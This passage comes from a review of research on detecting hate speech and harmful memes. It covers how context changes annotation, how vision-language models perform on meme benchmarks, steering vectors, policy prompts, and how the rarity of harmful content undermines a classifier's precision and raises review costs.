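The choice of posts probably explains much of the range. Pavlopoulos and Xenos and their colleagues sampled comments at random, most of which were harmless with or without context. Yu and colleagues picked comments that contained hate words, along with the comments before them and the replies to them. They also used three labels instead of two: hate, counter-hate (a reply that opposes hate) and neutral.

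Counter-hate was especially hard to recognise in isolation. Of the comments that annotators labelled counter-hate when they could see the previous comment, 55 percent had seemed neutral without it and 19 percent had seemed hateful. A moderator who can't see the conversation might therefore remove about a fifth of the replies that oppose hate.

Some of these changes would have happened anyway, because annotators sometimes disagree. None of the four studies measured this by having two groups label the same posts under the same conditions. In *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations*, Anuchitanukul, Ive and Specia (2021) provide a partial check. One of them reviewed the 1,070 labels that had changed in Menini and colleagues' data and judged that context had been needed for 55 percent of them, or about 7 percent of all the tweets. In another 21 percent, the first label had been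 wrong. In 14 percent the choice was arbitrary, and in 10 percent the context may have misled the annotators.

In Menini and colleagues' study, annotators labelled 18 percent of tweets abusive when they saw the tweets alone, and 10 percent when they also saw the context. Many of the tweets whose labels changed contained swearing between friends. In one thread, a user joked about making an angry phone call, and another replied in character, swearing and hanging up. The correlation between swear words and the "abusive" label fell from 0.77 without context to 0.39 with it. Annotators who see only the tweet apparently use swearing as a shortcut, and a classifier trained on their labels will learn the same shortcut.

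The drop from 18 to 10 percent may be larger than it would be for tweets in general. Menini and colleagues collected the threads about two years after the tweets appeared, when only 39 percent of the abusive tweets were still online, compared with 55 percent of the others. Twitter had probably removed some of the worst abusive tweets, so friendly swearing made up a larger share of those that remained.

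### Whether classifiers improve

Classifiers gained little from context in most of these experiments. Pavlopoulos and colleagues trained BERT on 10,000 comments labelled with context or on 10,000 others labelled without it. Its AUROC was between 0.73 and 0.76 with only the comment as input, and between 0.73 and 0.75 when the previous comment was added. The Perspective API's AUROC rose from 0.79 to 0.82 with the previous comment, but the difference was not statistically significant.

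This null result is only weak evidence that context is useless. Only 151 of the 10,000 comments labelled with context were toxic, so each test contained about 30 toxic comments. A gain of a few points would have been hard to detect.

An average over all posts can also hide a benefit. If 5 posts in 100 depend on context and a classifier learns to get 2 more of them right, its accuracy rises by only 2 percentage points. Xenos and colleagues found this with the Perspective API. Adding the previous comment made no visible difference over all 10,000 posts, but it reduced the error on posts where context had raised or lowered, by at least 20 percentage points, the share of annotators who saw toxicity. Even with context, the API made larger errors on these posts than on the rest.

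Yu and colleagues' dataset contains many more comments that depend on context, yet the gain there was also small. The F1 of their classifier, averaged over the three labels, rose from 0.58 to 0.61 when the previous comment was included in the input. They found a significant difference only for models that also had extra training data, so the gain from context alone could be due to chance, although they describe it as significant. Adding the discussion's title did not help.

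Other results are mixed. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (Brook and Markov, 2025) reviews three studies in which comments, article titles or usernames raised F1 by 2 to 6 points. It also reports that Menini and colleagues' classifiers did worse with context. But those classifiers had to predict different labels, and the smaller share of abusive tweets would by itself lower F1 for that class. *Context Matters* (2025) finds that features of the conversation can greatly improve the detection of abusive replies.

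The way researchers add context may explain some of the disagreement. Many join the earlier comments to the new one, so a classifier can mistake one user's insult for another's. Anuchitanukul and colleagues instead recommend models that track the conversation's structure, and report encouraging results.

All these experiments use a narrow form of context. *Confronting Abusive Language Online* (2020) argues that abuse has to be understood in its regional and historical setting, which a previous comment rarely supplies.

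### Memes together with their posts

The evidence for memes is thinner. Zhao and colleagues collected 1,565 memes from five Reddit communities, including one for programmers and one for British memes, and kept each post's text and most popular comment. They asked VLMs whether the text explained the meme or the meme illustrated a point in the text. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 83 percent of the time, GPT-4o 72 percent and the much smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B 61 percent. Flamingo, an older model that received the meme and the post's text combined into one picture, scored 52 percent, about the same as guessing.

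The models had more trouble explaining why someone had posted a meme. Zhao and colleagues scored these explanations by how closely they matched a reference answer, so a good one in different words could lose points. *Beyond the Literal* (2026) uses a prompt that may help with this task. The prompt includes the post's title and community, and instructs the model to describe the literal content before inferring what the poster meant.

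These tests measure how well models understand ordinary memes, and the dataset has no labels for harm. A model that understands a programming joke in its thread could still fail to recognize a racist one.

Brook and Markov tested harm detection on MAMI, a dataset of misogynous memes. They had Gemini 2.0 Flash write background information about each meme, such as who appears in it and what it alludes to, and gave this to a small classifier. F1 rose by up to 6 points. But Gemini was given only the meme, so the background could not include who posted it or why. The gain may simply come from Gemini interpreting the image better than the small classifier does.

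No study seems to have directly tested yet how the surrounding post affects the labeling and classification of harmful memes. Researchers would need to collect memes with their original posts, then have some annotators label the whole post and others only the image. A second image-only group would show how much the labels vary by chance. They could then train the same classifier with and without the post, and report results separately for memes whose labels changed when annotators saw the post.

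### What using context costs

One drawback of using context is the extra computing. In Xenos and colleagues' data, the average comment had 57 words and the previous one 69, so adding a single earlier comment more than doubles the text to process. They suggest reading the context only when it is likely to matter, and trained a model that predicted this from the comment alone with an AUROC of 0.80. The approach may work less well for memes. A reply such as "NO!!" is obviously incomplete, but nothing in the dishwasher joke suggests that the words around it could reverse its meaning.

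Some kinds of context raise more serious privacy concerns than others. Anyone who can see a post can usually see its text and comments. But to recognise a reclaimed insult, a platform may have to know or guess the poster's religion, ethnicity or sexuality. Researchers face a similar conflict. Zhao and colleagues removed usernames to protect posters, so their dataset cannot show how a poster's identity changes a meme's meaning.

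Account information can also lead a classifier to label posts by their author instead of their content. In one of the studies that Brook and Markov review, adding usernames and article titles raised F1 by 5 points. According to Pavlopoulos and colleagues, the comments in that study came from discussions of only ten news articles. The classifier may partly have learned which users tended to post hateful comments. This would not help it classify posts by new users, and it could penalise users from the training data for harmless posts.

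Past moderation errors would make this worse. Some removals of the Colombian cartoon came with strikes against the user's account, which Meta later reversed. If a classifier had counted those strikes as evidence, one wrongly banked image would have made it more likely to flag the same users' later posts.

People can also invent context. The person who posted the Squidward meme called it a parody only after Meta had removed it. A classifier that accepted every statement of good intentions would be easy to fool, so classifiers would have to check such statements against the rest of the post, as the Board did.

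Platforms can limit some of these drawbacks by asking for context only when a decision is disputed. Meta's *Adding Context to User Appeals* describes a commitment, made after the "two buttons" case, to let users state in an appeal that their post falls under an exception, such as condemning hate speech. Posters can then choose what to reveal about themselves. But an appeal comes after the removal, and as the Colombian case shows, hundreds of successful appeals may not correct the bank that caused the error. The option also doesn't help with harmful memes that stay up. A user who had reported the Squidward meme appealed, but Meta's system closed the appeal automatically.

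## Whether large vision-language models close the gap

People can often interpret a meme without seeing the post around it, because they recognise the format, the public figures and the events it refers to. A classifier can't learn much of this from a dataset of 10,000 memes. Vision-language models (VLMs) train on a large part of the public web before they are given any labelled memes, so they may already have learned what a cartoon frog can signal or which atrocity a caption alludes to. If small classifiers fail mainly because they lack such knowledge, VLMs should lose less accuracy on unfamiliar memes.

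### Five thousand memes from 500 designs

*FBHM* (Bhaskar, Rizwan and colleagues, 2026) tested VLMs on a benchmark that varies a meme's target separately from its method of attack. In ordinary collections, the two vary together. If most memes about one religion use irony and most memes about women use plain insults, a low score on the memes about religion could come from the target or from the irony.

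Four researchers spent about a month studying current memes, listed roughly 800 templates and picked 500 as base memes. Each base meme uses one of 25 rhetorical forms, such as visual metaphor, disguised spelling, sarcasm or counterspeech (speech that opposes hate). The researchers then made ten versions of each, changing only the group it mentions: Muslims, Jews, Black people, white people, women, men, transgender people, gay people, immigrants or disabled people. They set aside 500 of the 5,000 memes for adapting models and used the other 4,500, two-thirds of which are hateful, for testing.

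The table gives macro-F1 on three test sets. The last two columns, calculated here from the published accuracy and macro-F1, show how often each model flagged FBHM's memes.

| Model | Facebook | MAMI | FBHM | Hateful FBHM memes flagged | Harmless FBHM memes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, prompt only | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.46 | 71% | 78% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, fine-tuned on Facebook's memes | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 72% | 80% |
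| Qwen3-VL-8B, fine-tuned on MAMI | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.47 | 71% | 77% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, prompt only | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.52 | 65% | 60% |
| GPT-5-mini, prompt only | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 74% | 73% |

Tossing a coin for each FBHM meme would give an F1 of 0.57 for hateful memes and 0.40 for harmless ones, for a macro-F1 of about 0.49. Answering "hateful" every time would give F1 scores of 0.80 and 0, for a macro-F1 of 0.40. GPT-5-mini matches the coin toss, and all three versions of Qwen score slightly below it.

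GPT-5-mini flagged hateful and harmless memes almost equally often, so its verdicts barely helped tell them apart. Qwen flagged harmless memes more often than hateful ones. Many of FBHM's harmless memes oppose hate or mention a group in a joke that doesn't attack it, and the models mostly treated these memes as attacks.

Fine-tuning Qwen on Facebook's memes raised its score on them by about 6 points but left its FBHM score unchanged, so the gain did not transfer. However, Qwen already had trouble with FBHM before it was fine-tuned on memes, so Bhaskar and colleagues go too far in saying their results prove that existing models learn shortcuts from particular datasets.

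FBHM is also a poor guide to how these models would do on a real platform. Its designers chose forms of meme because current models mishandle them. They also made the memes themselves, as Facebook's annotators did, and all of them are in English. The 4,500 test memes come from only 450 designs, so they provide less independent evidence than 4,500 separately designed memes would. Facebook's memes and MAMI have been public for years, so some of them may be in the VLMs' training data, which would inflate the scores on these older datasets and exaggerate the drop.

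Some of the test labels may also be wrong, because an insult built on a stereotype about one group may make no sense, and so stop being hateful, when the target changes. A researcher who checked 200 of the test memes agreed with 188 of the labels, called eight borderline and disagreed with four, so wrong labels can explain only a small part of the failure.

### Disguised words, irony and counterspeech

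Three kinds of error recur in Qwen, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini:

- Unusual lettering or spelling can hide an insult from the model. It also causes false alarms, apparently because the model loses the friendly words in a caption but still picks up the name of the group.
- Hostile messages that pose as praise or concern often pass as harmless.
- The models flag counterspeech because it contains both hateful vocabulary and the name of a protected group.

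The errors on counterspeech are probably the most damaging, because a platform that acted on them would remove posts by people who object to hate. Misogyny detectors make similar errors when they flag feminist parodies.

*Beyond Accuracy*, from August 2026, found similar errors on 500 of Facebook's memes, half of them hateful. It tested four older models with a prompt alone, then with three labelled examples added. GPT-4o mini caught 51 percent of the hateful memes without examples and 57 percent with them. Qwen2-7B caught about a third either way.

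Some of the memes the models missed required only a simple inference to detect. One mocked a child with cancer without naming the illness, and the models labelled it a harmless joke. Another put a cheerful caption about a family trip over a picture of distressed migrants at a border. Qwen2-7B described the scene correctly but did not identify the combination as hateful. Recognising what a picture shows is evidently not enough, which counts against the idea that VLMs mainly need more knowledge.

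Examples in the prompt could also make a model's answers worse. Without them, LLaVA-7B recognised Nazi soldiers in a meme joking about the Holocaust and flagged it as harmful. With three unrelated examples, it described the image as an old photograph of people and called the meme harmless.

In other cases the verdict was right but the explanation was wrong. LLaVA-7B flagged a misogynous meme but quoted a phrase that does not appear in it. The study presents this as a sign of flawed reasoning, but the prompt told the models to give their verdict before their justification. The justification could not have influenced the verdict, so an error in it doesn't show how the model reached its answer. A wrong justification would still mislead a moderator who relied on it. The study gives no counts for its five types of error, so it cannot show which matters most.

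### Steering a model with 500 memes

Bhaskar and colleagues propose a remedy that leaves the model's weights alone. A VLM processes its input in layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers that the next one takes up. Their method adds a learned list, called a steering vector, to the output of every layer:

h′ = h + c × α × v

Here h is the layer's normal output, v is the steering vector, α is a learned weight for that layer, and c sets the overall strength. Training on 500 memes set aside for it adjusts v and α to push the model towards the correct label and towards the answers it would give if the prompt contained 32 labelled examples. The method trains about 131,000 parameters, compared with 29 million for the usual kind of lightweight fine-tuning.

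Steering raised the macro-F1 of the prompt-only Qwen on FBHM from 0.46 to 0.73. The published scores imply that the steered model flagged 83 percent of the hateful memes and 38 percent of the harmless ones. Changing the threshold alone would probably not have achieved this, because the original model flagged harmless memes more often than hateful ones. The steering vectors probably improved the model's ability to distinguish between the two.

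It's less clear whether the model learned to recognise hate or learned how this benchmark works. No base meme appears in both the steering set and the test, so the model could not succeed by remembering individual designs. But the same four people designed both sets, using the same 25 forms and ten groups. The steering set has 50 base memes, or about two per form. A model could learn from these that certain forms are harmless in FBHM and others hateful, without getting better at classifying memes from elsewhere.

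Qwen's scores on other datasets suggest that steering did not improve its general understanding of hateful memes. Its macro-F1 rose from 0.68 to 0.70 on Facebook's memes but fell from 0.79 to 0.77 on MAMI. Bhaskar and colleagues also used labelled memes from each dataset to choose a separate strength c for it, whereas a platform with a mixture of memes would need one setting for all of them.

Pixtral, another open model, is a partial counterexample. Steering raised its score from 0.59 to 0.69 on Facebook's memes and from 0.64 to 0.81 on MAMI. But putting 32 labelled examples in the prompt produced most of these gains, so steering may simply have given Pixtral a better threshold for answering "hateful".

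The comparison with ordinary fine-tuning may be unfair. Lightweight fine-tuning on the same 500 memes left Qwen at 0.47 on FBHM. When Bhaskar and colleagues applied it to the version already fine-tuned on Facebook's memes, the resulting model scored 0.69 on Facebook's memes and 0.80 on MAMI, almost the same as the original prompt-only model. It looks as if this training had little effect or the earlier fine-tuning was lost.

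They also covered parts of 200 memes to see what would change the verdicts of a steered Qwen model. For 84 percent of the hateful memes the model had caught, covering any single part did not change the verdict, which the researchers take as evidence that it combines picture and text. But the same was true of 62 percent of the harmless memes it had wrongly flagged, and a model that leans towards answering "hateful" would also produce stable verdicts.

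A better test would be to steer the model with 20 of the forms and evaluate it on the other five, or to use counterspeech and ironic memes collected by a different team. Steering also requires access to a model's internal numbers, so outside researchers cannot use it on closed commercial models.

### Larger and newer models

VLMs do better on older benchmarks. *Beyond Hate* reports that GPT-5.1, with only a prompt, was 80 percent accurate on a sample of Facebook's memes. GPT-5.1 missed 17 percent of the hateful memes and flagged 22 percent of the harmless ones. The errors of smaller open models were much less balanced, even after fine-tuning on the same labels. Qwen2.5-VL-7B missed 58 percent of the hateful memes and LLaVA-1.6 missed 75 percent.

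Small models can catch up if they receive more information during training. Qwen2.5-VL-7B reached 82 percent accuracy when it trained on Facebook's labels and two new labels, one for rude tone and one for intolerant content. The system that Xu and colleagues trained on background knowledge scored a macro-F1 of 0.83 on both MAMI and Facebook's memes. Most of its gain over training on labels alone came from the background knowledge, which raised macro-F1 on Facebook's memes from 0.75 to 0.82.

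This gain suggests that the model's original training had not supplied all the knowledge it needed, or had not linked that knowledge to memes. However, the system that wrote the background explanations was given each training meme's correct label and the group it attacked, so some of the gain may come from more detailed labels. All these scores are in-domain, so they don't show whether the added knowledge would help with memes from another source.

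The newest published tests on memes cover models from early 2026. *Small Cues, Big Consequences* (2026) tested four of these models on the 354 test memes from HarMeme without training them on that dataset.

| Model | Accuracy on HarMeme |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 69.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 61.8% |
| "Harmless" for every meme (calculated here) | 65.0% |

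Only Claude Opus 4.6 clearly beat the strategy of never flagging anything. Its AUROC was 0.78, lower than the 0.80 of a much smaller and older Qwen model that looked up similar labelled HarMeme memes without any meme training. (If Claude gave only yes-or-no answers, its AUROC would understate how well it could rank the memes.)

HarMeme's broad definition of harm probably explains part of these low scores. A model that applies a narrower definition will miss some of the memes labelled harmful, even if it interprets them correctly.

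*MemeLogos* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 also missed many harmful memes. The model caught 57 percent of them, and 87 percent of the memes it flagged were harmful. Its accuracy was 78 percent, compared with 81 percent for a simple classifier built on CLIP's image and text encoders.

GPT-5-mini flagged far too much on FBHM, whereas GPT-5.5 flagged too little here. The models and prompts differ, so the contrast is only suggestive, but a single threshold adjustment seems unlikely to fix both problems. Wang and colleagues also found that, when given no examples, most VLMs did worse with prompts in the memes' own language. Extra guidance can help: RepMD's notes on how harmful memes work raised GPT-4o's accuracy on Twitter memes from 2025 by about 13 points.

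No study seems to have tested the strongest models of late 2026 on hateful memes from an unfamiliar source. The weak results on FBHM come from an eight-billion-parameter model and two "mini" versions of commercial models, so they are weak evidence of what the best current systems can do. Running those systems on FBHM would be cheap and would at least show whether they still misclassify its harmless memes as hateful.

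### Writing the rule into the prompt

Unlike older classifiers, a VLM can take the labelling rule as part of its prompt, and this advantage doesn't depend on its knowledge of culture. An ordinary classifier learns a single P(y|x) from data labelled under one rule, whereas a prompted VLM can estimate P(y|x, r), where r is the rule. If the platform changes its policy, it can edit the prompt rather than rely on labels made under the old policy.

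If a meme is harmful under HarMeme's rule but allowed under Facebook's, a VLM could give either answer, depending on which definition is in the prompt.

A written rule can also settle questions that existing labels answer only implicitly. *Beyond Hate* compared Facebook's labels with its own new ones on 2,030 memes. Facebook's annotators had labelled more than 90 percent of the racist memes hateful, but only 35 percent of the 63 memes that attack people for their political views. A platform that fine-tunes a classifier on Facebook's labels adopts that boundary, perhaps without noticing, whereas a platform that prompts a model has to state which attacks it counts as hateful.

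The best evidence that such prompts work comes from ordinary posts. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) collected 4,000 posts from Bluesky, a social network, and labelled them under its rules. They first gave VLMs a short definition of each label, then added the general principles behind the policy and details of what each label covers and which exceptions apply. Bluesky doesn't publish its human moderators' instructions, so the researchers used a language model to write many of the detailed rules from the documentation of Hive, a company whose image classifier Bluesky uses.

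The details made the models flag roughly half as many posts in a random sample and raised F1 by up to 25 percent. With the full policy, Gemini 3.5 had an F1 of 0.60, the open model Gemma 4 had 0.52 and GPT-5.6 had 0.41. Bluesky's own moderation system made no false alarms, but its F1 was only 0.22 because it missed most of the unsafe posts. These scores are imprecise, since people judged only 27 of the 1,000 random posts unsafe.

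Majumdar and colleagues also tried replacing the detailed rules with ten examples of earlier decisions for each label. Gemini 3.5 scored about the same with examples (0.59) as with rules (0.60), but the examples cost almost three times as much to process. The comparison is slightly biased towards the rules, because the examples were Bluesky's own decisions, and the researchers judged about 16 percent of a sample of those decisions to be wrong.

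Models built for one fixed set of rules adapted poorly to others. Meta made the safety model Llama Guard by training a version of its general model, Llama 4, to detect a set list of harms. On the random posts, Llama Guard's F1 was 0.14 with its own list and 0.24 with Bluesky's policy in the prompt, while the general model scored 0.44 with the same policy. The specialised training seems to make Llama Guard partly apply its old rule even when given a new one, much as fine-tuning on one meme dataset does to other models.

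Most of Bluesky's labels concern nudity, violence or self-harm, so the study is only indirect evidence about hateful memes. FBHM's result is more discouraging, because the models could not distinguish the attacks from the counterspeech even with Facebook's definition of hate in the prompt. Supplying the rule helps when a model would otherwise apply the wrong one, but it doesn't help much when the model misinterprets the meme.

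Long policies also have exceptions, and a model has to work out which rule takes priority. For example, a ban on images of violence may not apply to someone who shares one to condemn it. In *RuleSafe-VL*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) split public policies from Meta, YouTube, Reddit and TikTok into 93 small rules and recorded how the rules interact. They then tested ten VLMs, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 2,166 image-text pairs. The first three rows of the table give macro-F1.

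| Task | Best model | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Find the rules that apply to a post | 0.693 | 0.912 |
| Work out how the rules interact | 0.648 | 0.867 |
| Recognise whether there is enough information to decide | 0.645 | 0.889 |
| Reach the right decision in every context given for a post | 35.4% | 84.2% |

The last task kept the post the same and changed its audience or purpose, for instance from general viewing to medical education. Models often got some of the versions right, but rarely all of them. The benchmark covers only nudity, dangerous behaviour and injuries, but this weakness matters for hate speech too, because the exceptions for condemnation and news reporting also depend on a post's purpose. Adding the list of rules and their interactions to the prompt changed scores on the third task by between −3.8 and +5.5 points, so making the policy more explicit does not reliably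 help.

Two models can also apply the same policy differently. In Majumdar and colleagues' study, Gemma 4 labelled a crude insult to Christians as intolerance, while Qwen3.5 labelled it as merely rude. When two of the researchers compared such disagreements, they often could not agree on which label was better. Part of the problem therefore lies in the policy's wording, which a better model would not fix.

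A written rule can cover a new hate symbol as soon as moderators know about it. After a Polish MP put out Hanukkah candles in parliament with a fire extinguisher, a platform could have added a sentence about extinguishers to its model's prompt the same day. But somebody would first have had to notice that extinguishers were being used as a hate symbol, and the sentence would have had to exempt ordinary pictures of them.

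Majumdar and colleagues leave open how VLMs respond when a platform changes its policy. Researchers could test this by having people label the same memes under two rules, such as Facebook's and HarMeme's, and prompting a VLM with each rule in turn. The memes whose correct label changes would show whether the model applies the rule in the prompt or a standard of harm learned in training.

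## How rare harmful content makes a good classifier unreliable

When harmful memes are rare, as they are in ordinary feeds, a model can apply the right rule, interpret most memes correctly and still be wrong about most of the memes it flags. The change from benchmark to feed is therefore a prevalence shift, meaning a change in how common harmful memes are.

### How common hateful memes are

Dataset makers seek out harmful memes because a random sample would contain too few to train on. About 35 percent of the training memes in Facebook's benchmark and in HarMeme are labelled harmful, according to counts in *Demystifying Hateful Content* (2025). The share is 50 percent in MAMI and about 67 percent in both FBHM and the Nepali memes of *MEME-Fusion@CHiPSAL 2026* (2026).

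In *Understanding Visual Memes*, Du, Masood and Joseph (2020) came closest to measuring the share of hateful memes in an ordinary feed. They collected about 7 million memes with text from some 200,000 Twitter users whose names and locations matched US voter records. They labelled 500 of these memes, each from a different random user, and found that three were hateful, or 0.6 percent (95 percent confidence interval 0.1 to 2.0 percent).

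The interval understates how rough the estimate is. People who tweet under their real names may post less hate, as Du and colleagues note. Taking one meme per user also gives little weight to the 4.6 percent of users who shared half the memes. All three hateful memes had political targets, with two attacking liberals and one a Republican politician. Facebook's rule permits most such attacks, so the count under that rule could be zero. Zero out of 500 would still be compatible with a true share of up to about 0.6 percent.

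Other banned content is rare too. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts prevalence on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026 at 0.07 to 0.08 percent for adult nudity and 0.20 to 0.21 percent for violent and graphic content.

### From recall to precision

Let p be the share of memes that are harmful, r the recall, and f the false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless memes that the classifier flags. Then

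precision = r × p / (r × p + f × (1 − p))

If 5,000 of 10,000 memes are harmful, a classifier with a recall of 80 percent and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent flags 4,000 harmful memes and 250 harmless ones, so its precision is 94 percent. If only 100 are harmful, the same classifier flags 80 harmful memes and 495 harmless ones, and its precision is 14 percent. The table applies the same two rates to other collections. The tweets in the last row come from a random sample described below.

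| Collection | Share harmful | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Nepali memes | 67% | 97% |
| MAMI | 50% | 94% |
| Facebook's training memes | 35% | 90% |
| Invented feed | 1% | 14% |
| Random Twitter memes | 0.6% | 9% |
| Random tweets | 0.29% | 4% |

The classifier is equally good at telling harmful memes from harmless ones in every row, so its AUROC would stay the same. But its F1 for harmful memes falls from 0.86 on a balanced dataset to 0.24 in the invented feed. Its accuracy rises from 87.5 to 95 percent because nearly all the memes in the feed are harmless, and the classifier labels most harmless memes correctly.

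A flag multiplies the odds that a meme is harmful by r / f, which is 16 in this example. Reaching 90 percent precision in the invented feed would require a ratio of 891. At the same recall, the classifier could then flag only about one in 1,100 harmless memes.

Published meme detectors are far from that. On Facebook's benchmark, GPT-5.1 had a recall of 83 percent and a false-alarm rate of 22 percent, a ratio of about 4. At those rates, under 4 percent of the memes it flagged in the invented feed would be hateful. Its false-alarm rate would probably be lower in a real feed, because many of the benchmark's harmless memes are confounders made to be difficult. In other datasets, the harmless memes are probably easier than those in a feed. Kirk and colleagues, for example, found theirs by searching for words such as "wholesome" and "food". A benchmark's false-alarm rate is therefore a poor guide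 to the rate on a platform, which strongly affects precision when harmful memes are rare.

Rarity alone does not change recall, the share of harmful memes that a classifier catches. The Arabic meme detector in *SZED at ArGuard Shared Tasks* (2026) missed 44 of 148 hateful test memes, or 30 percent, and would miss about the same share in a feed where similar hateful memes were rarer. The paper advises against using the system to make moderation decisions without human review.

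### Moving the threshold

The table shows the trade-off between missed harm and false alarms at four thresholds, for a million memes, of which 10,000 are harmful. It assumes that the scores of harmful and harmless memes form two bell curves of equal width, placed so that one threshold catches 80 percent of harmful memes and flags 5 percent of harmless ones, as above. These assumptions give an AUROC of 0.96. The last column assumes that one person reviews 800 memes a day.

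| False-alarm rate | Harmful memes caught | Harmful memes missed | Harmless memes flagged | Precision | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9,500 | 500 | 198,000 | 5% | 259 |
| 5% | 8,000 | 2,000 | 49,500 | 14% | 72 |
| 1% | 5,600 | 4,400 | 9,900 | 36% | 19 |
| 0.1% | 2,700 | 7,300 | 1,000 | 73% | 5 |

Going from the second row to the first catches 1,500 more harmful memes but adds 150,000 memes to review, or 100 for each extra harmful meme caught. The strictest threshold requires only five reviewers but misses almost three-quarters of the harmful memes. Enforcement can therefore have high precision, such as the 91 percent Meta reports for Facebook, and still miss a lot of harmful content.

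Correcting the scores for the lower prevalence with Bayes' rule makes a score of 0.14 mean a 14 percent chance of harm, which helps in choosing a threshold. But this trade-off remains, because the correction leaves the memes in the same order.

Platforms can also use more than one threshold. *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (2026) points out that moderation systems can allow a post, flag it, remove it or send it to a person, and that they have limited reviewers. In the example, a platform could automatically remove the 3,700 memes above the strictest threshold and have people review the next 54,000, about 10 percent of which are harmful. It would still remove 1,000 harmless memes without human review.

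### HateDay: a random sample of one day's tweets

Testing a detector under realistic conditions requires a random sample large enough to contain many hateful posts. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues built one for text, the HateDay dataset, and used it in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*. They took all public tweets from a 24-hour period in September 2022 and randomly drew 30,000 in each of eight languages and 30,000 from users in each of four countries: the United States, India, Nigeria and Kenya. They then added 15,000 tweets per language or country, chosen in proportion to early engagement (likes, replies, retweets and quotes), which brought the total to 540,000.

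Three trained native speakers labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral under Twitter's policy at the time. Offensive tweets were abusive or profane but did not attack a protected group, and the policy allowed them. Agreement between the annotators was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.50. The first author then checked every tweet that at least one annotator had labelled hateful.

On average across the eight languages, 0.29 percent of tweets were hateful. That still amounts to about 225,000 hateful tweets a day.

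Tonneau and colleagues tested the Perspective API and up to five of the most downloaded open hate speech classifiers for each language. They compared them by average precision, which is calculated by ranking the tweets from highest to lowest score, taking the precision up to each hateful tweet, and averaging these values. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the share of tweets that are hateful. The table gives the results for the Perspective API, which was the best detector in all eight languages. The shares of hateful tweets were calculated for this report from the published counts.

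| Language | Share hateful | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| French | 0.60% | 0.31 |
| Spanish | 0.32% | 0.28 |
| Portuguese | 0.11% | 0.21 |
| German | 0.25% | 0.12 |
| English | 0.19% | 0.11 |
| Arabic | 0.25% | 0.08 |
| Indonesian | 0.12% | 0.08 |
| Turkish | 0.50% | 0.02 |

The rarity of hateful tweets keeps all these scores low, but it does not explain the differences between languages. Turkish has the second-highest share of hateful tweets and by far the worst score, only four times that of a random ranking. Portuguese has the lowest share and the third-best score, though its sample contains only 32 hateful tweets. The three non-European languages have the lowest scores, which suggests that the detectors are worse at recognizing hate in those languages. English scores surprisingly low for the language with the most training data.

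No threshold gave both high precision and high recall in any language. GPT-5.1, with a definition of hate in its prompt, caught many of the hateful tweets but had very low precision.

Offensive tweets that attacked no protected group were the largest source of false alarms, making up 38 percent of the highest-scoring 0.5 percent of tweets. Detectors also flagged tweets that quoted or mentioned hate, much as VLMs flag memes that oppose it.

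Tonneau and colleagues contrast these results with detectors' better results on curated benchmarks. Prevalence alone could produce a large gap. About half the hateful tweets were among the 3.2 percent of tweets with the highest scores. Because only 0.29 percent of all tweets were hateful, roughly one tweet in 22 above that cutoff is hateful, a precision of 4.5 percent. The detector would wrongly flag about 3 percent of the non-hateful tweets at that cutoff. With the same threshold, on a benchmark where half the tweets were hateful but the kinds of tweets were the same, its precision would be 94 percent.

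Real benchmarks also differ from HateDay in content. Hate in the HateDay tweets most often concerns race, ethnicity or national origin, followed by gender. The violent tweets still online five months later include attacks on Tutsi, Greeks and Russians. None of these groups is among the ten in FBHM, and MAMI covers only attacks on women. A detector can therefore do well on such datasets without having to recognise the kinds of hate that matter in a particular country.

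### Whether a comparable sample of memes exists

HateDay covers only text, and no comparable sample of memes appears to exist. The sample that Du and colleagues labelled contained only three hateful memes, far too few to measure a detector's recall. The much larger collection that Zannettou and colleagues traced does not give the prevalence of hate, because its labels come from Know Your Meme entries.

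The random HateDay samples for the eight languages contain 706 hateful tweets. If 0.6 percent of memes are hateful, researchers would have to label about 118,000 random memes to find that many. They could label fewer by choosing a larger share of the memes that a detector scores highly and adjusting for this in the analysis, but they would still need a random sample of the low-scoring memes to find out what the detector misses.

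It is therefore unknown whether meme detectors rank hateful memes as well as text detectors rank hateful tweets. They may well do worse, because they must combine pictures and words. When Du and colleagues ran a text-based hate speech classifier on their memes, almost everything it flagged was a false alarm. That fits the arithmetic above, though the classifier may also have performed poorly on text taken from images.

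### Letting people review the highest scores

Poor precision matters less if a person checks each flagged post before the platform acts. Reviewing the top 3.2 percent of tweets, for example, would let people find about half the hateful ones without reading the other 96.8 percent. Tonneau and colleagues simulated a system of this kind. It ranks tweets by

predicted hatefulness × log(1 + engagement in the first ten minutes)

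and people review as many as they can, starting from the top. In the main version, three people look at each tweet and each person gets through 100 tweets an hour for eight hours a day.

Engagement with hateful tweets serves as a measure of how many people see them. With as many moderators as X, formerly Twitter, reported in 2023, the system could prevent 24.5 percent of this engagement on average across six languages. It made a real difference in English, French and German, but almost none in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese.

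The table shows what it would take to reach 80 percent in all eight languages. Costs are given as shares of Twitter's 2021 revenue of $5.08 billion.

| Goal | People checking each tweet | Moderators | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent 80% of engagement with hate | 3 | 21,665 | 7.9% |
| Prevent 80% of engagement with hate | 1 | 7,222 | 2.6% |
| Review 80% of hateful tweets | 3 | 26,654 | 16.6% |
| Review 80% of hateful tweets | 1 | 8,885 | 5.5% |

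The third row amounts to about 7 million tweets a day, or roughly 40 for every hateful one found. Preventing engagement with hateful tweets takes less work because 11 percent of them received 80 percent of the total engagement. Two-thirds had none in their first ten minutes.

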